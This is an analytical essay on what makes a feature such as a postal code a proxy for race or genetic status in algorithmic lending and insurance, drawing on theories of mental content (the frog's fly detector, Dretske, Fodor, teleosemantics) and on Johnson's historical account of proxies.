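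After comparing these definitions and several others, Tschantz concludes that none of them is the right one. Writers who use the word "proxy" may mean that P can predict S, that the model uses P, that the model has no access to S, that its decisions end up correlated with S, or that it uses P *because* P predicts S. Tschantz places Prince and Schwarcz's view in this last group. The word fits better when more of these conditions hold and when they hold more strongly, but Tschantz finds no combination that is clearly both necessary and sufficient. Tschantz suggests that attempts to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such will either adopt an artificially narrow idea of it or prohibit almost all classification.

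### Does this leave anything of the notion?

Johnson would not accept that conclusion. In the same abstract where she criticizes overly intellectual theories of proxies, she also criticizes overly deflationary ones, which treat the use of a proxy as nothing more than statistical correlation. Hellman quotes her asking when the relationship between a feature and a protected class is "meaningful", and a correlation can exist without being meaningful.

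Correlation alone is probably not enough to make a feature a proxy. Correlation is symmetric, so if postal code were a proxy for race merely because the two correlate, race would also be a proxy for postal code. But a feature can be about something that isn't about it in return, as a map of Lisbon is about the city while the city is not about the map. Correlation also can't account for error. If it were all that linked the Facebook group to the gene, the 90 members who pay more because of a gene they lack would only be exceptions to a pattern, not people the model got wrong.

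A defender can reply that better versions of the statistical account require more than bare correlation, so these points don't count against them. Prince and Schwarcz's test has a direction, since holding the gene fixed makes membership useless, while holding membership fixed leaves the gene as useful as before. Datta and Kilbertus both require a causal influence on the decision. But this causal requirement only partly answers the objection, because it concerns whether the program uses the feature P, not how P is connected to the attribute S. That connection is still an association in Datta's definition and partly a matter of choice in Kilbertus's.

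The defender might also ask why a proxy needs to be about anything. A regulator who learns that the price gap disappears once gene status is fixed knows that the insurer is benefiting from information the law denied it. That seems reason enough to stop the practice. And if Hellman is right about Johnson's own account, it probably would not count the group as a proxy at all. On East and West, the defender can keep the same position. The model there responds to something about the two places, perhaps local wages, that affects Black and white residents equally. That East is mostly Black is a reason to worry about disparate impact, but not to say that the lender is deciding by race.

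This defence is stronger for genes than for race. A laboratory can test whether someone carries a gene without considering what groups they belong to, so it is clear what it means to hold gene status fixed. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* questions whether anyone can separate race from its supposed proxies in the same way, because officials have used those features to decide what race people were. In the 1920s, American courts had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white and so eligible for citizenship. The appeals court's question to the Supreme Court described him by caste, ancestry and birthplace, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not white. If features like these helped to make people members of a race, a statistician who holds race fixed is also holding some of its proxies fixed.

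Prince and Schwarcz distinguish cases by why S predicts T. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so no further information would make the gene irrelevant. But sex might predict success in a job only because the job needs tall people. A hiring model without data on height might infer an applicant's sex from what she watches on Netflix, but this would not improve its predictions once the application included her height. Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect the second kind of proxy discrimination to become less common as firms gather more data.

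Race and loan repayment look more like sex and height than like Huntington's disease. Race predicts default largely because it tracks wealth, income and similar things. A lender that recorded all of them accurately might find that race added nothing to its predictions, and by Prince and Schwarcz's test nothing in its model would then be a proxy for race. The lender might still refuse many of the same Black applicants as before because they had less wealth, possibly as a result of past discrimination.

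## The frog's fly detector: how a signal comes to be about something

Correlations among postal code, race and repayment don't show whether postal code is about race. Philosophers found the same problem decades ago in a much simpler signal. When a fly passes in front of a frog, certain nerve fibres in the frog's eye fire, and the frog snaps at the fly. Most people would say the firing is about the fly, but it correlates at least as well with several other things. Anyone who thinks a proxy can be about an attribute needs a theory of what makes a signal about one thing rather than another, and the frog is a standard test for such theories.

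### What the fibres respond to

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) questioned the assumption that an eye sends the brain a point-by-point copy of the light that falls on it. A frog does not behave as if it had such a copy. It will starve among motionless food, and it leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled scrap of meat. Earlier researchers had studied frogs' eyes with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used shapes, patterns and things that a frog would eat or flee from, and looked for what the ones that drew a response had in common.

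The experimenters opened a small flap of bone in the frog's skull and recorded electrical activity from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the fibres' endings in the brain. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Small magnets held objects to the inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects from outside with a large magnet.

Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One group responds to sharp edges, moving or still, another only to moving edges, and another to dimming. The researchers found the fourth group the most remarkable and called its fibres "net convexity detectors". These fibres fire when a small dark object, no more than about 3 degrees across, moves through their part of the visual field. (A little finger at arm's length covers about 1 degree.) If the object stops there, the fibre keeps firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness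 ends the response permanently. Objects lighter than the background have almost no effect, and straight edges have no effect. When the researchers moved a dark 8-degree square through a 7-degree field, the fibre did not fire if an edge went first but responded well if a corner did.

In one demonstration, they used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph in front of the frog produced no response. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced a strong response, but this disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

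Lettvin and colleagues generally named a fibre after the quality that excites it most, though they were tempted to call these ones "bug perceivers". By their rule, these fibres detect small, dark, rounded things that move against their background. Bugs usually fit that description, but so does a lead pellet rolled past the frog.

### Fly, food or black dot?

The firing could be about a fly, food, any small dark moving thing, a fly or a pellet (whichever is present), or a pattern of light and shade on the frog's retina. What it is about determines when it is a mistake. This matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers think that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

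| If the firing is about | and a pellet passes | and a poisonous fly passes |
|---|---|---|
| a fly | mistaken | correct |
| food | mistaken | mistaken |
| a small dark moving thing | correct | correct |
| a fly or a pellet | correct | correct |
| a pattern on the retina | correct | correct |

The same dispute arises over other animals. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, describes dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target about 1 to 2 degrees across moves in a particular direction. Their activity sends the dragonfly along a path that ends in a catch about 95% of the time. People may disagree about whether this activity represents prey, a flying insect or a black dot, but Artiga notes that they are reluctant to conclude that nothing settles the matter. Answering "all of them at once" does not help much, since no scientist credits a dragonfly with representing a black,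 nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

The disjunction problem is to explain why the fibre's firing is about a fly rather than about a fly or a pellet. If a theory includes in the content everything that ever sets off the fibre, no firing can be an error. The distality problem is to explain why the firing is about the fly rather than something nearer in the chain of causes, such as the pattern that light from the fly forms on the retina. If the content were always the nearest cause, no animal would ever represent anything outside its own body.

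The disjunction problem is slightly wider than the problem of error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes someone think of dogs. She has made no mistake, but a theory still has to explain why her thought is about dogs and not about dogs or questions.

### Information

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain aboutness by information. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, report his condition as follows. A state is about X only if

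Pr(X given the state) = 1 > Pr(X)

This condition requires the state to make X certain when X was not already certain. If pellets sometimes set off the frog's fibre, its firing does not make it certain that a fly is there, so by this condition the firing is not about flies. The firing does make it certain that a fly or a pellet is there, and that the retina has the right pattern on it.

Dretske responded that only what happens during training determines what a signal is about. If an animal meets only flies while it is learning, the signal can come to be about flies, and a pellet that triggers it later will produce a mistake. This account does not fit the frog, whose fibres seem to need no training. Lettvin and colleagues describe what the fibres do as "genetically built in". When they cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to their original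 regions and layers of the brain.

Even for an animal that does learn, the restriction looks arbitrary. A pellet would have set off the signal during training if one had come along, and it is hard to see why the chance absence of pellets should decide what the signal is about.

### Can better statistics help?

Dretske's condition is only one way to derive a state's content from probabilities. Roche and Sober considered eight basic theories, two of them equivalent, that use only the possible causes of a state and the probabilities connecting those causes with it. Some require the state to make a candidate cause certain, or the candidate to make the state certain. In others, the content is whichever candidate the state makes most probable, whichever makes the state most probable, or whichever raises the probability the most.

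An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose 1,000 flies and 200 pellets pass a frog, one at a time. The right pattern forms on its retina for 900 of the flies and 100 of the pellets. The fibre fires for 95% of these patterns and never fires without one, so it fires for 855 flies and 95 pellets.

| Candidate | Chance of the candidate, given firing | Chance of firing, given the candidate |
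|---|---|---|
| Fly | 90% | 85.5% |
| Pellet | 10% | 47.5% |
| Fly or pellet | 100% | 79% |
| Pattern on the retina | 100% | 95% |

"Fly" does not come top in either column, and different numbers would not change that. In the left column, "fly or pellet" will beat "fly" as long as any pellet ever sets off the fibre, because every fly is also a fly or a pellet. In the right column, "fly" can beat "fly or pellet", as it does here, but it loses to the retinal pattern. The fly affects the fibre only by way of the pattern, so its 85.5% is a weighted average of the fibre's response with the pattern and without it:

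(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 85.5%

This average must be below 95% if flies sometimes fail to produce the pattern and the fibre fires more often with the pattern than without it. An earlier cause cannot be more closely tied to the firing, in this sense, than the cause it works through.

The left-hand measure can favour the middle of a causal chain. Roche and Sober constructed a case in which the state makes the middle cause about 68% probable and the nearest cause only about 63%. But that measure always fails on disjunctions. Roche and Sober found that each of the eight basic theories fails to solve at least one of the two problems. They then combined the basic theories into 240 hybrids, 120 that require several conditions to hold together and 120 that require at least one of several. None solves both problems.

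Using Pearson's r, the usual statistical measure of correlation, or a version of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another, didn't help either, because both fail on distality. Roche and Sober found one theory that passes both tests by comparing the squares of probabilities, but they call its formula "rather strange-looking". It also fails a harder version of the disjunction problem, in which each rival cause makes the state more probable, as flies and pellets both do for the frog.

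The tests were lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one set of probabilities, however unrealistic, and this makes the failures more damaging. The failures still do not show that every probabilistic theory must fail, and Roche and Sober want people to keep looking for one that works. The failures are also not evidence against theories that use something besides causes and probabilities.

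### Asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor added facts about what would happen if things were different. He first published his theory in 1987 and refined it in a 1990 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Suppose that dogs make a person think "dog", and that distant foxes sometimes do too. Foxes have this effect only because they look like dogs, so they would not have it if dogs didn't. But foxes could lose the effect while dogs kept it, if the person learned to tell the two apart. Fodor concludes that the thought is about dogs because the fox's effect depends on the dog's, but not the other way round.

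On Fodor's account, the fibre's firing means "small dark moving thing", rather than "fly" or "fly or pellet". The fibre responds in the same way to a fly and to a pellet of the same size, colour and movement, so any change that made it ignore such pellets would make it ignore flies too. Neither the response to flies nor the response to pellets depends on the other in the one-sided way Fodor requires. Both depend on the fibre's response to small dark moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly.

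The same reasoning creates a problem when applied inside the frog's eye. If the retinal pattern no longer made the fibre fire, flies wouldn't either. But if flies no longer produced the pattern, an experimenter could still produce it with a projector and make the fibre fire. The fly's effect on the fibre therefore depends on the pattern's effect, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the firing seems to be about the retinal pattern.

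A defender can answer that no single pattern has this role, because a fly produces a different one at every distance and angle. This answer works better for a person, who can recognize a dog by its bark, its smell or someone's description, than for a single fibre that responds to a fairly narrow range of patterns. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* reports a further difficulty, which concerns Fodor's assumption about which of a thing's properties cause a mental symbol. The paper discusses mental symbols in general, but the frog shows why the assumption matters, because a fly sets off the fibre by being small, dark and in motion, and its being a fly seems to contribute nothing more.

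### What the signal is for

Teleological theories use biological functions to explain what a state is about. They usually define an item's function as whatever earlier items of its type did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. An item can also fail to perform its function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a pineal gland that can't secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Teleological theories can therefore treat misrepresentation as another case of a body part failing to perform its function.

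Ruth Millikan applies this idea to the consumer of a signal, the part of the animal that uses it. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows. The signal's content is whatever had to be present in the past for the consumer to do its job. Ancestral frogs benefited from snapping when there was a fly to eat. The firing is therefore about a fly, or about food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet.

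This approach rules out the pattern of light on the retina as what the signal is about. The pattern helped produce the signal, but Millikan asks what else had to be true once the signal was there. As Artiga explains, the pattern does not explain how a catch nourished the animal. The main difficulty is choosing among descriptions of the catch itself. The prey that ancestral frogs caught were flies, nutritious, small enough to swallow and free of poison, and each of these properties helped cause the consumer's success. Artiga doubts that general rules about good causal explanation will exclude enough of these descriptions.

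Karen Neander looks instead at the part of the animal that produces the signal. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, Neander's 2017 theory holds that a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Natural selection favoured eyes whose fibres responded to small dark moving things, because in a pond those things are often food. On this theory, the firing is most plausibly about a small dark moving thing. That agrees with how Lettvin and colleagues name fibres, and with what a neuroscientist needs to explain how the eye works.

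It also means that a frog could fill its stomach with pellets without misrepresenting any of them. Neander can reply that the frog's behaviour is mistaken but its vision is not, because its eyes did what they evolved to do. That seems reasonable for a fibre that treats pellets and flies alike. But Neander's theory has more trouble with distality than Millikan's does. Selection also favoured fibres that responded to the right retinal patterns, so responding to those patterns seems to be one of their functions too. Neander needs a further reason to say that the signal is about the object in the pond rather than the pattern on the retina.

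If an exact duplicate of a frog had come together by chance an hour ago, its fibres would fire at the same flies, and it would catch as many of them. But on either theory the firing would be about nothing, because nothing selected those fibres for anything. This is a strong form of externalism about content, since what the signal is about depends on events before the animal existed. Some philosophers reject teleological theories because of this example. Others accept the result because, without a history of selection, the duplicate has no malfunctions either, so nothing it does counts as an error.

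The dispute remains open. The main objection to teleological theories, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not determinate enough to fix what a state is about. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan denies that informational or teleological theories pick out content as precise as people assume mental states have.

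### From the frog to the postal code

The frog example gives some support to Johnson's view that correlation isn't what makes a feature a proxy. In the invented city of North and South, 90% of borrowers in the South are Black. The share who are either Black or left-handed is probably higher, yet nobody would call postal code a proxy for being Black or left-handed. A southern address also correlates better with having signed a lease or deed in the South than with race. Someone who looked only for the best correlate of postal code would therefore find one of these before race.

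This analogy is not a proof, because Roche and Sober studied theories about the content of perceptual beliefs, and the statistical definitions of a proxy do not claim to explain content. A defender of Prince and Schwarcz can reply that the protected attribute comes from the law, which never mentions left-handed people. Choosing the attribute in advance avoids both problems, but it does not explain how the postal code is about race, if it is.

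Facts about the past can distinguish between candidates for what a signal is about when probabilities can't. If pellets had never come near a frog until last week, they played no part in the evolution of its eyes, even if they often set off its fibres now. A historical account of proxies could work similarly. Past discrimination may well explain why so many Black residents live in the South, whereas nobody arranged the city's streets by handedness.

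But flies help explain why the frog has the detector at all, whereas discrimination may explain who lives where but not why postal codes exist. Post offices drew up the codes to deliver mail, and no process like natural selection gave them the function of indicating race.

Perhaps the relevant function belongs to the lender's model and not to the postal code. Some philosophers allow functions to come from learning, and one proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that a process keep some items and discard others. Training a model might then qualify, since it gives weight to features that help. But this would give postal code the function of helping to predict repayment, and the model's use of the code would not be about race on a theory like Millikan's or one like Neander's. On a theory like Millikan's, it would be about whether the applicant will repay,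 because that has to be true for the loan to succeed. On a theory like Neander's, it would more likely be about the applicant's address.

A banker who chose postal codes to exclude Black customers would give them a function that did involve race, as a designer gives a tool its purpose, but that only brings back the intention account. A looser definition of function has other problems. Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is whatever X does that explains why X is there. He later conceded a counterexample, in which a man grips a pole and an electric current running through him keeps him from letting go. Wright's formula implies that the function of the man's grip is to let the current through. A lender could be in a similar loop if its refusals kept the South poor and that poverty kept postal code useful, but it would be strange to say that the code was *for* keeping the South poor.

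The historical account therefore cannot simply take a biological theory and substitute race for the fly. Johnson's version relies on externalism more broadly, and has to explain how a history of discrimination can determine what a postal code is about without giving the code a function.

### Dopamine as a proxy

Neuroscience also uses "proxy" in a largely unrelated sense. John and colleagues treat signals carried by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as proxies for value. An animal cannot directly measure how much a food or an action will benefit it, so its brain relies on a signal that usually accompanies the benefit. Addictive drugs can raise the signal without providing the benefit. More generally, John and colleagues hold that whenever a system selects by an imperfect measure of its goal, it creates pressure that tends to make the measure worse.

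Some commentators who replied to the article in the journal question whether it is right to speak of goals here. One finds words such as "goal" and "agent" misleading, because the theory is supposed to cover processes in which nobody intends anything. A failure is a mismatch between what happens and what somebody wants, so whether a process has failed depends on whose wants count. Addiction is a failure by the standard of a person's long-term plans, but the dopamine system may be working just as it should. This commentator would instead describe one system trying to control a second through a signal that carries information about the second, which adjusts in response.

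Another commentator is more willing to speak of purposes that nobody consciously chose, but wants an objective way to identify them. One suggestion is that a process has a goal only if the system must spend energy to reach it and reaching it helps to keep the system going. The same commentator objects that John and colleagues confuse natural selection with an agent's selection of an action. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can't choose a step for the sake of a later result, as an agent can.

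These objections overlap with the dispute about the frog. If a dopamine signal is about value, a drug makes it misrepresent value, but if the two merely correlate, the drug has only broken the correlation. John and colleagues may not need anything stronger than correlation for their purposes. A postal code raises a different question because the complaint is that it stands in for race, which the lender may not have wanted to track. Dopamine stands in for something the animal needs to track, much as a credit score stands in for repayment.

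## Postal codes and race: Johnson's historical account

By the time the United States Post Office introduced postal codes in 1963, decades of discrimination had affected who lived where. Johnson's theory of proxies relies on that history rather than on the codes' purpose.

### Redlining

In 1933 Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation to refinance mortgages that homeowners were struggling to repay. Later in the decade, the agency graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by how risky it considered lending there. Its maps showed the best neighbourhoods, graded A, in green and the worst, graded D, in red. The surveyors' forms had spaces for the share of Black and foreign-born residents, and neighbourhoods with Black residents usually received a D.

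Historians disagree about how much harm the maps did. The agency had made most of its own loans before it drew the maps, and some of those loans went to Black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration, which Congress created in 1934, probably had more influence. It insured private mortgages against default, which made lenders willing to accept smaller deposits and longer repayment periods. Its manual for valuers treated racial mixing as a threat to property values and recommended deed clauses, called covenants, that prohibited people of other races from living in a house.

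Private citizens discriminated too. Developers wrote racial covenants, estate agents showed Black buyers houses only in certain areas, and white residents sometimes attacked Black families who moved in elsewhere. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce racial covenants, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibited discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. By then many Black families had missed years in which white families built wealth through home ownership, and many cities were still segregated. A lender that looks at an applicant's postal code today therefore learns something about both race and wealth, whatever its reason for looking.

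### What the theory says a proxy is

In a definition Hellman quotes, Johnson says a feature is a proxy for a protected class (the people who share a protected attribute) when a decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does "in virtue of a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against members of that class. Johnson calls this the Pure Explanatory Theory of Proxy Content.

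In the lending case, the chain might start when estate agents, developers and federal officials keep Black families out of most of a city, so the families settle where they can. Many of their children and grandchildren stay, because they inherit houses there or cannot afford to leave. The Post Office gives the area a code. Much later, a lender's model learns that people with that code repay less often, and the lender refuses them loans. Those applicants, rather than others, have that code because of what the agents, developers and officials did, so the code is a proxy for race whether or not anyone at the lender knows the history.

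On Johnson's definition, a feature can also be a proxy because of discrimination by someone other than the decision-maker. In the veterans' case, the Supreme Court disregarded the military's treatment of women because Massachusetts was not responsible for it. Veteran status would still be a proxy for sex on Johnson's definition if the armed forces discriminated against women by keeping them out, and this explains why the preference picked out so few of them.

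Johnson calls the theory "pure" because the feature does not have to correlate with the class at the time of the decision. Hellman prefers to call it historical, since the rival accounts also appeal to explanation. For Prince and Schwarcz, the correlation between P and S must explain why P is useful in predicting T. On the intention account, the explanation is someone's aim of selecting by S. Johnson's theory differs from both in using past discrimination as the explanation.

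### The argument for it

Johnson's abstracts and the passages that Hellman quotes suggest an argument along these lines:

1. A program with no data on a protected attribute can still make decisions on the basis of that attribute.
2. Whether it does so depends on what explains its picking out the people it does.
3. Neither a person's intentions nor a statistical correlation is the right kind of explanation.
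4. Discrimination against the protected class is the right kind.
5. What a representation is about can depend on its surroundings and history, including a history of discrimination.
6. Therefore, if discrimination against a class explains whom a feature picks out, the feature is about that class, and a program that uses it decides on the basis of the protected attribute.

Most people who object to race-blind lending models already accept that a program can decide by race without racial data. Defenders of the intention account don't accept this, at least for ordinary machine learning, so the argument starts from a premise they would dispute.

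Examples outside discrimination give some support to the appeal to explanation. If two students hand in the same essay, similarity alone doesn't make one a copy of the other. One is a copy if the other explains why it reads as it does. *Proxies Aren't Intentional; They're Intentional*, Johnson's abstract for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, gives a corresponding "explanatory criterion" for programs, under which a program reasons on the basis of protected-class features when the protected classes explain why it picks out the individuals it does.

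Johnson objects to the rival accounts, arguing that people can use proxies without a sophisticated plan and that the focus on correlation in machine learning and disparate impact law is a red herring. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* gives some evidence for the second objection. It reports that the features people readily call proxies for race, such as postal code, income and criminal history, may correlate with race less than a person's online purchases or location data. If people had only correlation in mind, they should call online purchases a better proxy. A defender of the statistical account could reply that people should indeed call them a better proxy, and that most don't because they haven't seen the data.

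Even if explanations matter, it is less clear why only an explanation that begins with discrimination should count. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that uses people's vocabulary. They assume that education is related to religion, so the model could disadvantage religious people. Under Prince and Schwarcz's account, this is indirect discrimination but not proxy discrimination if vocabulary is useful for reasons unrelated to religion. Under Johnson's, the answer depends on why education and religion are related. Vocabulary may be a proxy for a faith if universities used to turn away its members and their families still have less education as a result, but not if members have always preferred to leave school early.

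### How externalism enters

The argument's fifth step comes from the philosophy of mind. The abstract in York University's YFile describes Johnson's view as anti-individualist, the philosopher Tyler Burge's term for externalism. Putnam's example of water showed how the content of a word could depend on chemistry, and in Burge's best-known example content depends on how a community uses a word. A man believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because doctors and other speakers apply "arthritis" only to joints. Burge then imagines a community that also applies the word to pains in the thigh. If the same man had grown up there, with the same body and sensations, his belief would have had a different content and might have been true.

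Johnson needs this kind of social externalism because discrimination is something people do to one another. According to the York abstract, a proxy is about a protected attribute if and only if it "constitutively" depends on discrimination against marginalized groups. One thing depends constitutively on another when the other is part of what makes it the kind of thing it is. The philosopher Donald Davidson used sunburn as an example. A sun lamp could leave skin in exactly the same condition as the sun would, but the lamp's burn would not be sunburn. Similarly, two columns of postal codes could contain the same numbers, and only the one with a history of discrimination behind it would be about race.

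### A list that outlived its neighbourhood

The theory differs most from its rivals where the correlation has disappeared. An example is the list of streets that the bank manager drew up in 1950 to keep out Black customers, and that his successors still use. Suppose that 5,000 people lived on those streets in 1950 and 4,500 of them were Black, in a city where one resident in five was Black. Since then, a new railway station has attracted commuters of every background. The streets still have 5,000 residents, but only 1,000 are Black, the same share as in the rest of the city.

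Living on a listed street no longer reveals anything about an applicant's race, so the Bayes factor is 1 and Datta's measure of association is 0. The list therefore stopped being a proxy for race on a statistical account as the population changed, but it is still one on Johnson's theory, because the manager's treatment of Black applicants in 1950 is why the bank refuses people on these streets and not on others.

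Suppose a second bank refuses applicants from the same streets because an engineer who had never heard of the manager's list once marked them on a flood map. Both banks could run the same program on the same data and refuse the same people, but only the first bank would be using a proxy for race. An auditor could discover the difference only by looking through old records.

People may disagree about whether this result is right. A Black applicant whom the first bank refuses can object that it is applying a rule someone wrote to keep her out, and it isn't obvious that a change in who lives near her answers that objection. But 4,000 of the 5,000 people the rule now excludes are not Black, and a Black resident of the city is no more likely than anyone else to be among them.

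American constitutional law has considered both the origin of a rule and its present effect. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote away from people convicted of certain minor crimes. Its drafters had intended it to disenfranchise Black voters, and it still disqualified them at a higher rate than white voters. The Court relied on both facts, so the case does not establish that a racist origin is enough to invalidate a rule that no longer has a discriminatory effect.

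The example also shows that discrimination can enter the explanation in two places. In the ordinary lending case, discrimination explains why certain people live in an area, while the lender's reason for using postal codes is innocent. In the case of the list, it explains why the bank uses those streets and has little to do with who lives there now. Johnson's definition concerns the use of a feature "to pick out the individuals that it does", which seems broad enough to cover both cases, though someone could accept one as a proxy without accepting the other.

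### Hellman's proposal of 2023

Hellman proposed a similar account in a 2023 law review article and then criticized it. On this account, P is a proxy for S when P correlates with S and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Postal code is therefore a proxy for race in a city segregated by discrimination, but the old list is not a proxy because the correlation no longer exists.

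The two accounts also differ in that Johnson's chain begins with acts of discrimination, whereas Hellman's proposal also allowed other injustices. This matters to people who think of racism mainly as a feature of institutions. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022), in *Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*, discusses proxy discrimination from the standpoint of structural theories, which explain racism by unequal power and not only by individual choices and bad intentions. Suppose that a state pays for schools out of local property taxes, so children in poor districts get worse schools. This can happen without anyone treating a child worse because of race. Hellman's proposal could count the result as an injustice directly. Johnson's definition requires tracing the districts' poverty back to discriminatory acts, which would not be hard in many American cities.

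Hellman's proposal could be true even if postal codes are about nothing except places. A lender that uses postal codes passes on the effects of earlier discrimination, but so does a charity that offers food to anyone who is hungry. Johnson's stronger claim, that postal codes are about race, is meant to explain why the lender, unlike the charity, is also making its decision *on the basis of* race.

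### Two ways a program can reason with proxies

Johnson allows for two ways for a program to reason with proxies. One requires the proxy itself to be about the protected class. If postal code is the sole input to a lender's model, only the code could be about race. Johnson describes the content the code would have as new to philosophical theories of mind and language, which suggests she does not expect existing theories to account for it.

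The other way requires an explicit representation, an internal state of the program that stands for the protected attribute. In the invented city of North and South, a model could combine applicants' supermarkets and phone companies into a number that was high for most Black applicants and low for most white ones, and base its decision on that number. If the number represented race, the program would be much like a clerk who works out an applicant's race from her name and then refuses her. Johnson calls this "regular, old, run-of-the-mill discrimination".

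That second kind of case does not depend on a history of discrimination. The number could represent race even if the two groups had come to prefer different supermarkets for innocent reasons. The supermarket data would not have to be about race either, just as a detective can use a footprint to identify a burglar without the footprint being about him. But the claim that the number represents race does need a theory of representation, since the frog's fibres showed that a state can track something closely without being about it.

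The distinction affects where an investigator should look. Evidence that a postal code is about race would come from the history of a city or a company, while evidence of an explicit representation would come mostly from inside the program. A lender could therefore pass an inspection of its model and still be using a historical proxy.

### The Facebook group again

Hellman's counterexample to Johnson's theory is an insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Discrimination probably doesn't explain who joins the group. As Hellman points out, people with the disease, and their families and friends, might find comfort in one another's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them. The group would then not be a proxy under Johnson's definition.

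Four cases separate Johnson's theory from Hellman's 2023 proposal and from the strict version of Prince and Schwarcz's test:

| Is the feature a proxy? | Prince and Schwarcz (strict) | Hellman's 2023 proposal | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal code, for race, in a city that discrimination segregated | No, if it also tracks wealth | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook support group, for the gene | Yes | No | No |
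| The 1950 list, for race, after the population changed | No | No | Yes |
| The same streets on the flood map, for race | No | No | No |

Membership in the Facebook group would, however, be a proxy for the gene under the explanatory criterion in Johnson's Washington University abstract. That criterion requires the protected classes themselves to explain why the program picks out the people it does, and carrying the gene explains why most members joined. The definition that Hellman quotes from the published paper is narrower because it requires discrimination *against* the class to be the explanation. The broader criterion classifies the Facebook group correctly but loses what was distinctive about the historical account, since it would apply equally well in a society with no history of discrimination.

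Johnson could accept that the group is not a proxy and say that the insurer is doing something else wrong, such as evading a medical privacy law. The York abstract refers to marginalized groups, and carriers of a gene for a rare disease may not be one. But this reply gives up an example that many people find as clear as postal code. Her appeal to explicit representation doesn't help much either, because if the insurer's model has only a yes-or-no column for membership, it may contain no other state that could represent the gene.

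The theory gives an even stranger result in Prince and Schwarcz's version of the case, where the group campaigns for African Americans' access to BRCA testing. If discrimination in healthcare explains why African Americans lacked access to testing, it also helps to explain why the group exists and who is in it. On Johnson's theory, membership would then be a proxy for race and probably not for the gene. Prince and Schwarcz concluded the opposite on both points. They could object that Johnson's theory leaves out why the insurer's model uses group membership. Johnson could answer that the people who pay more would not have been in such a group without the discrimination.

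### Income, unpaid debts and lead

Hellman's only counterexample to the historical account, the Facebook group, concerns a feature that the account does not count as a proxy. The account may also count too many features as proxies. Hellman notes that it makes income a proxy for race if past racial discrimination explains why income picks out the people it does. The same could be true of exam results, credit records, length of home ownership and pending criminal charges. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that courts have declined to treat a pending charge as a proxy for race despite its high correlation with race.

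Johnson may accept some of this. She argued in 2021 that the practical proxy problem has no purely algorithmic solution, and a society with a long history of discrimination could plausibly contain proxies nearly everywhere. But if discrimination kept Black families from building savings, it also helps explain who falls behind on a debt. A theory that therefore counts both postal codes and records of unpaid debts as proxies for race loses the distinction many people draw between them.

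Suppose a clinic tests children's blood for lead and treats those with high levels. Because of housing discrimination, Black children in the city are more likely to live in old houses with lead paint. Discrimination therefore helps explain which children the clinic treats, so on Johnson's account a high lead level seems to be a proxy for being Black. Johnson can reply that using a proxy is not always wrong, and nobody would object to the treatment. But it is still odd to say that a measurement of lead is *about* race.

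Johnson could require discrimination to play a large enough part in the explanation. Hellman quotes her as saying that in cases that feel morally dubious, the use of the proxy must have a "significant, explanatorily robust connection to the protected classes". Suppose "robust" means that the connection doesn't depend on the details of what happened. Segregation in American cities easily meets this condition, because covenants and violence would probably have produced much the same neighbourhoods even if federal officials had never drawn a map. But the lead example would meet it too, since almost any history of housing discrimination would have left more Black children in old houses. "Significant" also needs a threshold, as "at least in part" did for Prince and Schwarcz.

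The flood map raises the same difficulty. It was not a proxy as long as the newcomers moved to the listed streets for the railway. But if they came because houses there were cheap, and the houses were cheap because the first bank had refused to lend on them since 1950, then discrimination also explains who lives on those streets. The rival bank would then be using a proxy for race, even though its list didn't originate in discrimination and four in five of the people it refuses aren't Black.

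### When is a postal code wrong about race?

If a postal code can be about race, it should be able to misrepresent someone's race. In the city of North and South, it is natural to say that the southern code presents an applicant as Black, and is therefore wrong about the 100 white borrowers who live there.

Johnson's definition does not give this result by itself, because it determines which class a feature is a proxy for, but not how the feature presents any particular applicant. Past discrimination may also explain why the white borrowers live in the South, if it kept houses there cheap and they could afford nothing else. The same history would then explain why every southern borrower, Black or white, lives there, and it would not make the code right about some and wrong about others. This is a version of the disjunction problem, in which an explanation that covers every case does not distinguish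 the errors from the correct cases.

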